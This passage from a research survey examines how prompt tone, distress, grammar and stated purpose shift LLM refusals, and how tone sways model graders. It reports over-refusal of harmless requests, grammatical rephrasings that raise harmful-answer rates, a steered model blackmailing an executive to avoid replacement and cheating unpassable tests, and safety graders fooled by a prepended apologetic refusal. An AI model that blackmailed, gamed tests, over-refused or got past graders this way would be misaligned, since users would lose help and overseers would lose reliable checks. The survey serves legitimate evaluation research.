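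Real users often mix their feelings into the request. Miao and colleagues had Qwen3-8B rewrite the distressed requests in this way, and the program then flagged only 7.3% of Llama's responses and 5.7% of Qwen's. But the models offered sympathy without an answer much more often. If those responses are included, Llama left 41 of 124 harmless requests unanswered and Qwen left 38, nearly a third each. A tester who looked only for refusal phrases would have concluded that mixing in the distress made the models more helpful.

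The rewriting may have caused some of these failures. Qwen checked that the distress remained and was no longer in a separate opening, but the paper describes no check that the request was still clear. There was also no calm version, rewritten to the same extent, for comparison.

### Locating and reversing the shift

Miao and colleagues also looked for the effect of distress inside the models. As a language model reads a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. For each layer, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict whether the model would answer or refuse, based on the activations at the last token before the response. They trained the classifiers only on calm requests and kept the layer with the best predictions, which was layer 22 in Llama and layer 25 in Qwen.

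The classifier's weights define a refusal direction, w. The further the activations lie along it, the more likely the classifier thinks a refusal is. For each pair of requests, the shift towards refusal is

shift = w · (h_distressed − h_calm) / σ

Here h is the list of activations, the dot product measures how far the difference points along w, and σ is the standard deviation along w among calm requests. Distress moved harmless requests towards refusal by an average of 0.16 standard deviations in Llama and 0.21 in Qwen, but it hardly moved harmful requests.

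Since refusal involves more than one direction, the researchers then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Out of 16,384 features, they chose the 32 most closely aligned with w. They averaged the change that distress made in these 32 features and converted it back into activations, which gave a vector v. Their correction subtracts this vector from the activations of a new request:

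h_corrected = h − ρv

The correction removes the average measured shift in these features when ρ = 1, and more when ρ is larger. It changes one layer at one position and needs no retraining.

The chosen features influence refusals. When the researchers pushed activations towards refusal within these features, the share of calm requests that went unanswered rose from 18.2% to 32.8% on Llama and from 5.7% to 12.5% on Qwen. A similar push within randomly chosen features had much less effect.

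Removing the measured shift did little, however. With ρ = 1, Qwen's rate for distressed requests fell from 22.9% to 18.8%, which reversed about a quarter of the increase that distress had caused. A control using random features lowered it to 21.4%. Llama's rate fell by 0.5 points, or one request. The shift in these 32 features therefore seems to explain only a small part of the effect.

For their main results, Miao and colleagues made the correction much stronger, with ρ = 20 for Llama and ρ = 10 for Qwen:

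| | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed harmless requests unanswered | 21.4% | 7.3% | 22.9% | 7.3% |
| Calm harmless requests unanswered | 18.2% | 4.2% | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| Distressed harmful requests answered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.1% |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 58.4% | 60.3% | 65.0% | 61.5% |

On Qwen, the correction nearly closed the gap in refusal rates between distressed and calm requests. But the model also answered three more harmful requests and lost 3.5 points of accuracy on general knowledge, a drop unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). On Llama, the correction lowered refusal rates for both kinds of request by 14 points. That reduction is useful, but it left the gap at about three points.

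These rates come from the same phrase-matching program. When the researchers sorted the responses by content instead, they found that the correction raised the number of distressed requests that got an answer from 98 to 112 on Llama and from 110 to 119 on Qwen. About half of the requests that had gone unanswered before the correction still went unanswered. The correction also did little for requests with the distress mixed in, where the number of responses that gave sympathy but no answer fell from 34 to 33 on Llama and from 36 to 31 on Qwen.

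Some simpler remedies did worse on one of the two rates. One existing method, which makes refusal words less likely as the model writes, cut the share of harmless requests that Llama left unanswered to 4.7%, but made it answer 32% of the harmful ones. Miao and colleagues also had each model restate the request in neutral wording before answering. This cut Qwen's rate for harmless requests to 3.6%, but it then answered 7.8% of the harmful ones. A prompt intended to reduce over-refusal helped Llama somewhat but raised Qwen's rate to 41%.

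### Grammar and stated purpose

Polite and blunt requests often differ in grammar. "Tell me how to kill a Python process" is a command, and "Could you tell me how to kill a Python process?" is a question. If a model refuses the command more often, the reason may be its grammar rather than its lack of courtesy.

Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Mood Matters*, tested the effect of grammar alone. They took 100 harmful commands and 100 harmless ones on related subjects, and had a language model rewrite each in seven other grammatical forms. They tried each request ten times on each of 16 models and counted a failure if the model gave a harmful answer at least once. For every model, the failure rate for harmful requests was higher in the worst of these forms than for commands, by 15 to 71 percentage points.

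Over-refusal also depended on grammar. Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, refused 25 of the 100 harmless requests when they were phrased as commands and 30 when they were phrased as statements, but only 8 to 17 in the other six forms. It also answered harmful requests most often in those six forms. Changing the grammar therefore made the model more or less willing to answer overall, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The harmless requests in this test look suspicious, and a separate check on everyday requests found no sign that a command alone causes refusals.

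The researchers then looked for features inside Gemma that respond to grammar and influence refusals. Strengthening a feature associated with commands made the model refuse every harmful request it had previously answered that was not phrased as a command. It also made the model refuse about half to two-thirds of the harmless ones. Strengthening randomly chosen features by the same amount turned only 18% of the answers to harmful requests into refusals. Weakening the command feature had less effect, and the model then gave harmful answers to only 8% of the harmful commands. Grammar is therefore one of several influences on refusal.

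A stated purpose can matter even more. Kanke (2026), in *DeflectBench*, asked four leading models to respond to 80 claims with a misleading argument, such as an attack on the person making the claim. The requests came with different purposes, and these are the refusal rates for four of them:

| Purpose | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None stated | 37.6% | 32.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
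| Examples for debate students | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A political campaign | 85.2% | 100.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| An open intention to manipulate | 66.2% | 99.9% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

Changing the purpose of the request took GPT-5.5 from never refusing to always refusing on the same 80 claims, while DeepSeek and Grok hardly reacted. Kanke contrasts this with the claims themselves, for which average refusal rates differed by only 11 percentage points. This overstates the contrast, because the averages include the two models that almost never refuse. Individually, Claude's refusal rates varied by 16 points between subject areas and GPT-5.5's by 5, so purpose still mattered far more than subject.

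Purpose is part of a prompt's framing, not its tone, and models have good reason to refuse when the stated purpose is to manipulate people. When the purpose was educational, the models also named the rhetorical trick in about 90% or more of their responses, which made those responses more suitable for teaching than for campaigning. Kanke notes that the prompts also varied the model's role and the output format, so purpose may not explain the whole difference. Two models labelled the refusals and agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.97), but no human checked their labels.

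Given these results, a test of tone should keep the purpose and grammatical form constant, for example by comparing "Could you tell me" with "Could you tell me, you useless machine".

### Explanations from training

Tone may affect models because of the text they learn from. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, point out that knowing how people feel makes it easier to predict what they write, since a frustrated customer writes differently from a satisfied one. A model that learns to predict human writing should therefore learn to represent emotions. Developers then train it to play a helpful assistant, which Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes as a character with human-like traits. In the text the model learned from, people often comfort a distressed person before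 turning to practical matters, and the assistant may do the same.

This explanation implies that a model should represent emotions before anyone trains it as an assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they compared emotion-related activity in the finished model with activity in the version that had only learned to predict text. The two correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally difficult ones. But learning from ordinary text doesn't explain why a model would refuse a harmless request for a story, because models learn most of their refusals later.

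A second explanation is that the later training teaches models to refuse based on superficial cues. If most harmful requests in the training examples are commands, a model may learn to refuse harmful commands rather than harmful requests in general. Klerings and colleagues examined the training data for three families of open models and found that 59% to 87% of the prompts ended in a command, depending on the dataset. They then trained the Llama 3.1 8B base model with safety examples written either only as commands or in varied grammatical forms. With the varied examples, the failure rate fell from 85% to 8% for the form that had caused the most failures, but rose from 0% to 23% for commands, perhaps because fewer of the safety examples were now commands.

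Klerings and colleagues changed the training data and measured the result, so their study is good evidence that training examples can make refusals depend on wording. It fits Yin and colleagues' earlier finding that Llama 2's chat version was far more sensitive to abusive prompts than its base model. Training examples may also explain the effect of distress, but this is still a guess. When Llama declined to explain how to construct a deceptive story, it suggested seeing a mental health professional, which sounds like a response it learned for people in crisis. One could test this by adding harmless requests from distressed users, with full answers, to the training examples. If raters favour warm responses, preference training might also teach a model to comfort users instead of answering them.

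### Emotion patterns inside models

A third line of research concerns what happens inside a model when a conversation involves emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. To find a pattern for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over the stories about that emotion and subtracted the average for all emotions. Researchers can then use a method called steering, in which they strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model runs and see how its behaviour changes.

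Steering had large effects on some kinds of misconduct. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model played a company's email assistant and learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs without steering, in 72% with the "desperate" pattern strengthened and in none with the "calm" pattern strengthened. In the programming tasks mentioned earlier, where no honest solution could pass the tests, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% with "desperate" strongly suppressed to about 70% with it strongly amplified.

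Strengthening the patterns for "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, and weakening them made it harsher. When a user claimed that their paintings predicted the future, the model normally suggested coincidence, but with a stronger "loving" pattern it called the paintings a gift.

These experiments changed the model's activations but left the user's words the same. When the researchers did change the words, they mostly measured activations rather than behaviour. For example, the "terrified" pattern grew stronger when the dose of Tylenol a user reported taking rose from 1,000 to 8,000 mg. Since only one digit changed, this also shows that the model responds to what a message means.

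The model also doesn't simply take on the user's emotion. In eight prompts where the user's mood didn't suit the response, the model's emotion patterns at the end of the user's message barely correlated with those just before the response (0.11). The "loving" pattern rose in all eight, including one where the user complained about a useless answer. So a threat from a user may not make a model "desperate", and the finding that desperation leads to cheating can't by itself explain why some models lose accuracy under threat.

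The most direct evidence linking wording to misconduct comes from six versions of the blackmail scenario, each run 50 times. Versions that produced a stronger "desperate" pattern also tended to produce more blackmail. But there were only six versions, and they may have differed in ways other than emotion.

Sofroniew and colleagues use the term "functional emotions" and do not claim that the model feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) replies that even the functional comparison has only partial support. In people and animals, an emotion reorganises attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, but the patterns in Claude affect its output without doing that. The dispute matters little to testers, who only need to know whether a change in wording changes behaviour.

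### Valence, arousal and refusal words

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) directly connects internal emotion patterns to refusals. Psychologists often place emotions on two scales: valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to agitated. Sun and colleagues found directions corresponding to both scales inside Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, and steered the models along them.

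Steering toward lower arousal increased refusals, and steering toward higher arousal reduced them. In one test, Llama normally refused 86.5% of harmful requests, compared with 93.5% when researchers lowered arousal moderately and 59.5% when they raised it by the same amount. In a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, refusals rose from 20% to 86% at the lowest arousal. But at the strongest settings, 29% to 71% of the output was abnormal text, so the moderate results are more informative.

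Sun and colleagues think the effect comes from individual words. In Llama, 77% of refusals began with "I can't", and none of the helpful responses did. Words typical of refusals lie towards the unpleasant, low-arousal side of the model's emotional map, while words such as "Here" and "Yes" lie towards the pleasant side. Moving the model's activations towards either side makes the words on that side more likely, and a response that starts with "I can't" usually continues as a refusal.

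To test this, the researchers froze the scores that determine how likely the model is to choose each of 21 such words. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 86.5% to 26%, while freezing the scores of 21 random words had no effect. Refusals therefore depend heavily on these words, but emotion may not work only through them. With the scores frozen, lowering arousal slightly still raised refusals from 26% to 44%. Steering may have affected the scores before they were frozen, or it may also work in some other way.

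Sun and colleagues also changed the users' words. They put negative emotional sentences before the requests, and all of these sentences moved the activations towards low valence and low arousal. The sentence with the largest shift increased refusals by 30%. This agrees with Miao and colleagues' finding that distress makes models less likely to answer. Together, the studies provide two kinds of evidence:

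| Study | Effect of changing the user's words | Effect of changing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Miao and colleagues | Distress raised Qwen's rate of unanswered harmless requests from 5.7% to 22.9%, partly because the program counted apologies | Removing the measured shift lowered the rate to 18.8% |
| Sun and colleagues | A negative sentence raised refusals by 30% | Lower arousal raised refusals and higher arousal reduced them |
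| Klerings and colleagues | Gemma refused 25% of harmless commands and 8% to 17% of the same requests in six other forms | A stronger command feature turned about half to two-thirds of harmless answers into refusals |
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Emotional messages changed the activations, with little evidence about behaviour | A stronger "desperate" pattern raised blackmail from 22% to 72% |

The findings on distress and arousal seem to conflict. Miao and colleagues found that distress, which they define as unpleasant and agitated and therefore high in arousal, made models answer less. In Sun and colleagues' steering experiments, higher arousal made models answer more. Unpleasantness may outweigh agitation, since lower valence also raised refusals from 8% to 55% in one of Sun and colleagues' tests. Or the model's arousal direction may not match what people mean by arousal. The positions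 of single words along that direction correlated with human ratings at only 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. Both teams used Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, so a simple way to test these explanations would be to measure where the distressed openings fall on the valence and arousal scales.

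## The tone of the instructions given to a model grader

The tone of a model grader's instructions might change its grades, much as the tone of a user's prompt can change an answer. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, the most direct test so far, found that tone hardly affected most graders. The clearest exception gave grades closer to people's when its instructions were either very rude or very polite, probably because both made it grade more strictly.

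### Eight graders and five levels of politeness

The graders scored passages from 0 to 3 for relevance to a search query. The 3,498 query-passage pairs came from two public tests of search engines, for which the US standards agency NIST had human scores. The instructions had five levels of courtesy, each with three wordings. The rudest included "Score this passage. Don't waste my time with explanations." and the most deferential included "I would be incredibly grateful if you could kindly evaluate". Five cheaper models scored every pair twice, and three larger ones scored a fixed 40% of the pairs.

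The table shows each grader's agreement with the human scores, measured by weighted kappa, and how it changed at the two extremes:

| Grader | Kappa, neutral | Change when rude | Change when deferential |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.430 | +0.054 | +0.053 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.327 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.434 | −0.001 | −0.010 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 0.486 | −0.008 | −0.004 |
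| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.441 | +0.013 | −0.047 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.374 | +0.001 | −0.008 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.497 | +0.011 | −0.012 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.445 | −0.023 | −0.006 |

Only DeepSeek V4 Flash showed a large and regular response to tone. The 95% confidence intervals for its two gains, 0.038 to 0.070 and 0.040 to 0.066, are well above zero. Its kappa also varied 1.58 times as much between politeness levels as among paraphrases of the same level, while for five of the other graders this ratio was below 1. The gain could matter to someone choosing a grader, because DeepSeek has the sixth-highest kappa of the eight with neutral instructions but would have the third-highest with rude ones if the others kept their neutral instructions.

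Gemini 3.5 Flash's loss of 0.047 comes from one of the three deferential paraphrases, which cut its kappa from 0.45 to 0.27. With the other two, it agreed with people slightly better than it did with neutral instructions. The researchers therefore attribute the loss to that paraphrase's particular wording rather than to deference.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the only grader classed as a reasoning model, wrote 120% more reasoning tokens when the instructions were rude, but it also agreed least with people under those instructions. The extra reasoning evidently didn't make its scores more accurate.

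### A stricter grader or a better one

Insults and deference both brought DeepSeek's relevance scores closer to human scores. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* explains that they changed how strictly DeepSeek graded more than how well it told relevant passages from irrelevant ones. With neutral instructions, its scores averaged 0.543 points above the human ones, and both extremes made it stricter. A grader that scores too high can agree better with people just by becoming stricter, even if it gets no better at recognizing relevant passages.

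The account uses three quantities:

- The strictness gap is the grader's average score with neutral instructions minus the average human score. A positive gap means that the grader is more lenient than people.
- The drift is the grader's average score in a given tone minus its average with neutral instructions.
- The alignment change is the resulting change in the distance between the grader's average and the human one:

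alignment change = |gap + drift| − |gap|

Kappa should rise if the alignment change is negative, because the tone has then moved the grader towards the human standard, and fall if it is positive.

Suppose that a rude instruction lowers a grader's average score by 0.20. For a grader with DeepSeek's gap of +0.543,

alignment change = |0.543 − 0.20| − |0.543| = 0.343 − 0.543 = −0.20

so agreement should rise. For a grader that is already slightly stricter than people, with a gap of −0.10,

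alignment change = |−0.10 − 0.20| − |−0.10| = 0.30 − 0.10 = +0.20

so agreement should fall. A grader can also overshoot. With a gap of +0.05, the same drift leaves it 0.15 too strict instead of 0.05 too lenient, and agreement should again fall.

According to this explanation, whether rudeness helps depends on the human assessors as well as the model grader. If the assessors were more generous, rudeness could worsen DeepSeek's results instead of improving them.

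### How well the account holds up

The researchers had predicted in advance that a lower alignment change would go with a larger gain in kappa. They tested this on the seven graders other than Gemini 3.1 Pro, each in four non-neutral tones, for 28 comparisons. The rank correlation was −0.799, where −1 would mean that the two always rank in opposite order. It was still −0.680 without DeepSeek, so that one unusual grader doesn't account for it.

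But both quantities come from the same scores, so a few odd queries could have affected both. To prevent this, the researchers split the queries into two halves, calculated the alignment change on one half and the change in kappa on the other, then swapped the halves. The correlation between the two changes was −0.683. Shuffling which grader's alignment changes were paired with which grader's changes in kappa gave a p-value of 0.019.

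The split removes shared noise but not the arithmetic connection between a grader's average and kappa. When a lenient grader's average moves towards the human average, kappa will usually rise even if the grader has not become more discerning. A stronger test would adjust each grader's scores so that their average is the same in every tone, then compare kappa again. If DeepSeek's extra 0.05 disappeared, severity would be enough to explain it.

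The researchers acknowledge that their account is observational, since they never set a grader's severity directly. They used only one politeness classifier and three paraphrases per level. Their rude instructions also discouraged explanations, but that can't account for the whole pattern, because DeepSeek gained just as much from deferential instructions.

### Why the rankings changed less

If tone mostly changes a grader's severity, it should have little effect on which passages the grader puts first. The researchers checked this with NDCG@10, which measures how well the top ten results are ordered. In a common version, each passage's human relevance score is divided by log₂(i + 1), where i is its position, so relevant passages count for less further down the list. The sum of these values is then divided by the sum for the best possible order, so a perfect ranking scores 1.

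If people scored two passages 3 and 2, the right order totals 3/1 + 2/1.585 = 4.26 and the wrong order totals 2/1 + 3/1.585 = 3.89, so the wrong order scores 3.89/4.26 = 0.91. Across all eight graders and four non-neutral tones, the largest average change in NDCG@10 was 0.011, about the same as making this swap for one query in eight. Only one of the 32 confidence intervals excluded zero, and chance alone would produce one or two.

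This is evidence that tone had little effect on discernment, and it is better evidence than the correlation. But the order of the passages changed somewhat. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, ranged from 0.743 to 0.947 between each tone's ranking and the neutral one. If no passages were tied, 0.743 would mean that about 13% of pairs of passages had changed order. Many of these changes may have been too far down the list, or between passages too similar in relevance, to affect NDCG@10.

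Some reordering is also likely when a grader becomes stricter on a scale with only four scores. Two passages that both got a 2 may now get a 2 and a 1, although the grader's underlying ranking of them hasn't changed. The researchers didn't decide in advance how much change would be harmless, so they don't conclude that tone's effect on rankings is harmless.

### Exams, essays and code

A study of exam marking shows how easily a harsh tone can be confused with a harsh marking policy. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had models mark 570 students' code from a computer vision exam worth 35 points. The standard instructions told the grader to be "a strict but fair teaching assistant". A harsher version had three parts:

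| Instruction | What it adds |
|---|---|
| "You are a HARSH teaching assistant." | A harsh role |
| "Award the MINIMUM defensible score" for incomplete or faulty work | A rule about marks |
| "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly." | A second rule about marks |

With this version, 14 of 17 open-weight models were off by at least 8 points on average, while two human markers differed by 2.6 points. Three of the models gave almost every student zero.

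The two rules caused nearly all of the increase in error. In three models that the researchers examined more closely, the harsh role alone changed the average error by less than two points, while adding both rules raised it to between 20 and 26 points. One model, Mistral Small, still had an error of 25 points when the researchers replaced "HARSH" with "FAIR" but kept the rules. Someone who compared only the full harsh version with the standard one could easily have blamed the tone for the increase.

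Results from a second exam, in machine learning, support the severity account. Most models had marked this exam too generously with the standard instructions, and the harsh version made seven of the 17 more accurate. The more generous a model had been, the more the harsh version tended to help or the less it hurt (r = −0.73, p = 0.002). On the first exam, where no model had been much too generous, the harsh version helped none of them. Harsh rules differ from a rude tone, but whether they helped or hurt depended in the same way on how generously the model had marked originally.

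Models given the same instructions can differ widely in how strictly they mark essays, even when they are similarly good at telling better essays from worse ones. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models score 977 Brazilian practice essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56, so by that measure they were about equally good. Yet the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the strictest 189 points below.

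Eleven of the 12 models were stricter than people, but all seven search graders in the main test of the severity account were more lenient. Claude Haiku 4.5 was in both studies, and it graded passages too generously and essays too harshly. A tone that made it stricter would therefore bring its grades closer to people's for passages but further from them for essays.

Studies of code review are less informative about tone. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review* (2026), models reviewed code generated from prompts in different styles, which had passed tests at similar rates (54% to 57%). Approval rates varied with the reviewing model and the persona in its instructions, although Anthropic's models responded identically to every persona. The study varied gender cues rather than courtesy, and the code also differed in length and structure, which a reviewer may legitimately consider.

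### Safety grading

Safety tests often report an absolute figure, the share of responses that a grader labels harmful, so a stricter or more lenient grader changes the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade six models' responses to 400 harmful requests, using 12 sets of instructions with the same definition of harm. The share of DeepSeek V3's responses labeled harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, so a developer with a limit of 20% could pass or fail the same model by rewording the instructions. The range for GPT-4.1 was only 2.1 percentage points.

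Zhang didn't vary courtesy, but the wording of the instructions seems to have changed how severe the grading was. The instructions came in four groups of three, and within a group only the surface wording differed. In every group, the third wording gave the highest harmful rates for the same five of the six models. One of these wordings called the grader a "seasoned content safety specialist", while others used phrases such as "senior AI safety evaluator". Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so it is unclear whether the stricter wording made the grading more or less accurate.

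Information about consequences can also make a grader more lenient. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to the grader's instructions about what the scores would mean for the model under test. A grader based on DeepSeek-R1 rated 33.1% of a set of subtly harmful responses as unsafe without the sentence, and 23.3% with one stating that high scores would lead to the model's release to millions of users. None of the grader's written reasoning mentioned the consequence. This is an effect of framing, but a polite or emotional instruction could easily include similar information, such as "Please be careful, this model's future depends on you."

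*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two grader instructions on ten questions, one starting "You are an impartial judge" and the other "Please act as a fair and unbiased evaluator". The graders' majority verdict changed on several questions, but the second instruction also told them to work step by step, so the result can't be attributed to courtesy.

### A rude or polite user in the transcript

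There seems to be no direct test of whether a user's tone changes the assistant's grade. The closest study is *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026), in which 18 models answered yes-or-no questions about how well human call-centre agents had handled 3,000 calls. Among other changes, the researchers added a label such as "angry customer" or "VIP customer" as background information.

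The models reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of their verdicts, averaged over all the changes, which included the customer's mood and the agents' names and past performance. These averages don't isolate the effect of mood, and a mood label may affect a grader differently from a page of insults.

An angry message can also contain a claim about the assistant's work. For example, "Wrong again, you idiot" both insults the assistant and claims that it failed. There is evidence that such claims influence graders. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) inserted claims about the correct verdict into the material that graders of AI agents read. On four of five datasets, a claim that the agent had failed overturned more correct verdicts than a claim that it had succeeded. The claims had the most effect when placed in the grader's instructions or in a user message at the end, and about half as much in the middle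 of the transcript.

A test of the user's tone should therefore vary insults and complaints separately. Suppose an assistant correctly says that water boils at about 90 °C at 3,000 metres, and the user then asks whether this matters for pasta. A tester could write four versions of the user's question, with and without the insult "you useless machine", and with and without the false complaint "That's wrong". The assistant's replies would be the same in all four versions, and the grader would score only whether they were correct. If the grader also scored the assistant's manners, a lower grade for ignoring an upset user might be fair.

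For a larger test, a model could produce the rewrites. *Beyond Ideal Instruction* (2026) includes a prompt for making a user's messages impatient and hostile while preserving the task. The prompt also calls for blame, so a tester would need to remove the blame from the versions that should contain only an insult.

### Absolute scores and rankings

Absolute scores matter when a score alone decides something, such as whether a student passes, whether a model meets a safety limit, or what label goes into training data. An evaluator should then use plain instructions, keep their exact wording fixed, and have people score a sample of the same material. The evaluator can use the sample to measure the strictness gap and subtract it from the grader's scores. This is safer than choosing a rude or deferential instruction that happened to raise kappa on one task, since it may lower kappa on the next.

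Sunkavalli tested this correction on the Brazilian essays. The graders' typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-scored essays, 162 with 30 and 160 with 100. Most of the benefit came from the first ten, but the correction couldn't fix disagreements about individual essays. At a pass mark of 600, one strict grader wrongly failed 56% of all the essays before the correction. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, which is still far too many for an exam.

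Evaluators need to measure the gap again whenever the instructions or the model change. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, which evaluators could mistake for a decline in students' writing. Evaluators with thousands of human-marked answers can also train the grader on them. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small models this way, and harsh instructions then raised the models' average error by at most 0.32 points.

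When only the ranking matters, a uniform change in severity does little harm, as long as every candidate gets the same instructions. The evaluator should still repeat the grading with several neutral paraphrases and report which candidates change rank. In Zhang's test, DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate with all 12 sets of instructions, but the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording. A single set of instructions is therefore not enough evidence to claim that one of those two is safer.

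Another option is to have the grader choose the better of two responses, because a stricter grader can be stricter with both. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) compared how often 25 graders gave the same verdict when the instructions were reworded and when they were repeated unchanged. Rewording reduced agreement by 18 percentage points when graders rated a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, but by only 3 to 5 points when they chose between two texts. Part of that difference probably comes from the task, since coherence verdicts remained the least stable even when the researchers reduced the five ratings to two categories.

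## The tone of the response being graded by a model

Having a grader choose between two responses guards against its general strictness but not against the effect of tone, since only one of the responses may contain an apology or angry wording. The best-known problem in safety grading is that some graders wrongly take an apology as a sign that a response is safe. When model graders judge helpfulness, the best-known problem is that they strongly favour responses without emotional wording.

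### An apology before a harmful response

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 model graders from 2023 and 2024. Safety specialists wrote 576 prompts on subjects such as self-harm, misinformation and toxic language, and several language models answered them. This gave 2,303 pairs of responses, half of them about child sexual abuse. The graders chose the safer response in each pair or declared a tie.

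The researchers then added five artefacts, none of which makes a response safer or more dangerous:

- an opening apology ("I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this"), followed by the whole original response
- a friendly ending ("Is there anything else I can help you with?")
- a fake source
- longer wording with the same meaning
- a different position, with the response shown first instead of second

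They measured each artefact's effect in two ways. In the tie test, a grader compared a response with a copy that had the artefact. The content was the same, so the right verdict was a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost.

In the model comparison, the two responses came from different models, as in a real evaluation. The researchers added the artefact to all of one model's responses and measured how much its win rate changed. They then did the same for the other model and averaged the two changes.

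These are the results for the apology, along with each grader's agreement with human raters on the original pairs:

| Grader | Tie test, net preference for the apology | Model comparison, change in win rate | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | +97 | +15 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | +83 | +13 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | +76 | +12 | 69% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | +67 | +10 | 66% |
| Llama 3 70B | +66 | +6 | 71% |
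| Llama 3 8B | +48 | +12 | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | +46 | +4 | 70% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | +40 | +5 | 65% |
| Mistral Large | +39 | +1 | 68% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | +1 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 62% |

In the tie test, GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology, but the same apology moved win rates between different models by only 15 points. Responses from different models usually differ in content, and an apology can reverse the verdict only when the grader would otherwise rate them nearly equal. The tie test exaggerates the practical damage because it makes every comparison as close as possible. It is still a good way to find out which graders have the bias, since its results correlate at 0.92 with the changes in win rate across the 11 graders.

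A shift of 15 points is still large enough to change which of two models looks safer. A model that wins 43% of its comparisons would win 58% if it apologised before every response. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, because repeating the grading without any artefact changed win rates by at most 0.6 points.

Command R preferred the version without the apology, possibly because claiming to be unable to respond and then responding is a contradiction.

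The friendly ending and the longer wording moved win rates by no more than about two points. The result for length may be too favourable, because the graders' instructions included a worked example in which a longer rewording of the same answer counted as a tie. None of the examples included an apology. Tone was not the largest problem for these graders, since position changed win rates by up to 29 points. Fake sources lowered them by up to eight.

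### Why an apology passes for safety

Models often apologise when they refuse a dangerous request, so apologetic responses are safer on average. A grader that has learned from such text may treat the apology itself as a sign of safety, and so rate a harmful response as safer than it is when it opens with an apology.

Comparing a grader with human raters won't necessarily reveal that it is favouring apologies instead of judging safety. Suppose the raters pick the safer response in each of 100 pairs. In 80 pairs, only the safer response contains an apology, and in the other 20, neither does. A grader that always picks the response with an apology, and chooses at random when there isn't one, will agree with the raters on all 80 of the first pairs and about 10 of the rest, or about 90% overall.

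In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's results, Llama 3 70B agreed with people most often and still had a net preference of 66 for the apology. Command R Plus was almost unaffected by the apology but shared the lowest agreement. (A grader that declares many ties is hard to sway and may also agree less with people, so Command R Plus isn't necessarily better at recognising safety.)

It is less clear that the graders were responding to tone. The added sentence includes both "I'm sorry" and "I cannot respond", so it combines an apology with a refusal. The friendly ending contained no refusal and had almost no effect, which suggests that the refusal may matter more than the courtesy. Testing "I'm sorry for the delay" and "I cannot respond to this" separately could distinguish the two effects. Without such a test, the result is evidence of a bias towards apologetic refusals, and only weak evidence about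 apologies in general.

### Newer safety graders

In September 2026, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a similar test with newer graders. They took 300 harmful responses and 300 refusals from a public collection and added fixed text before or after them, without changing the responses themselves. The graders labelled each response on its own as safe or unsafe. The table shows how many correct "unsafe" verdicts became "safe" when an apologetic refusal came before the harmful text, and how often the grader changed its verdict when it simply saw the same text again:

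| Grader | Changed by an apologetic refusal | Changed on repetition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 19.9% | 0.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 8.3% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3.5% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o mini, other instructions | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.7% | 0.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.4% | 1.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0.3% | 1.5% |

GPT-4o mini, which also had the bias in the 2025 study, was the most affected, but four of the other models changed no more verdicts than they did when the test was simply repeated, so the bias is avoidable. Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b were both built specifically to screen for unsafe text, but only Llama Guard 4 was vulnerable. Zhou and colleagues didn't test any of the strongest current models.

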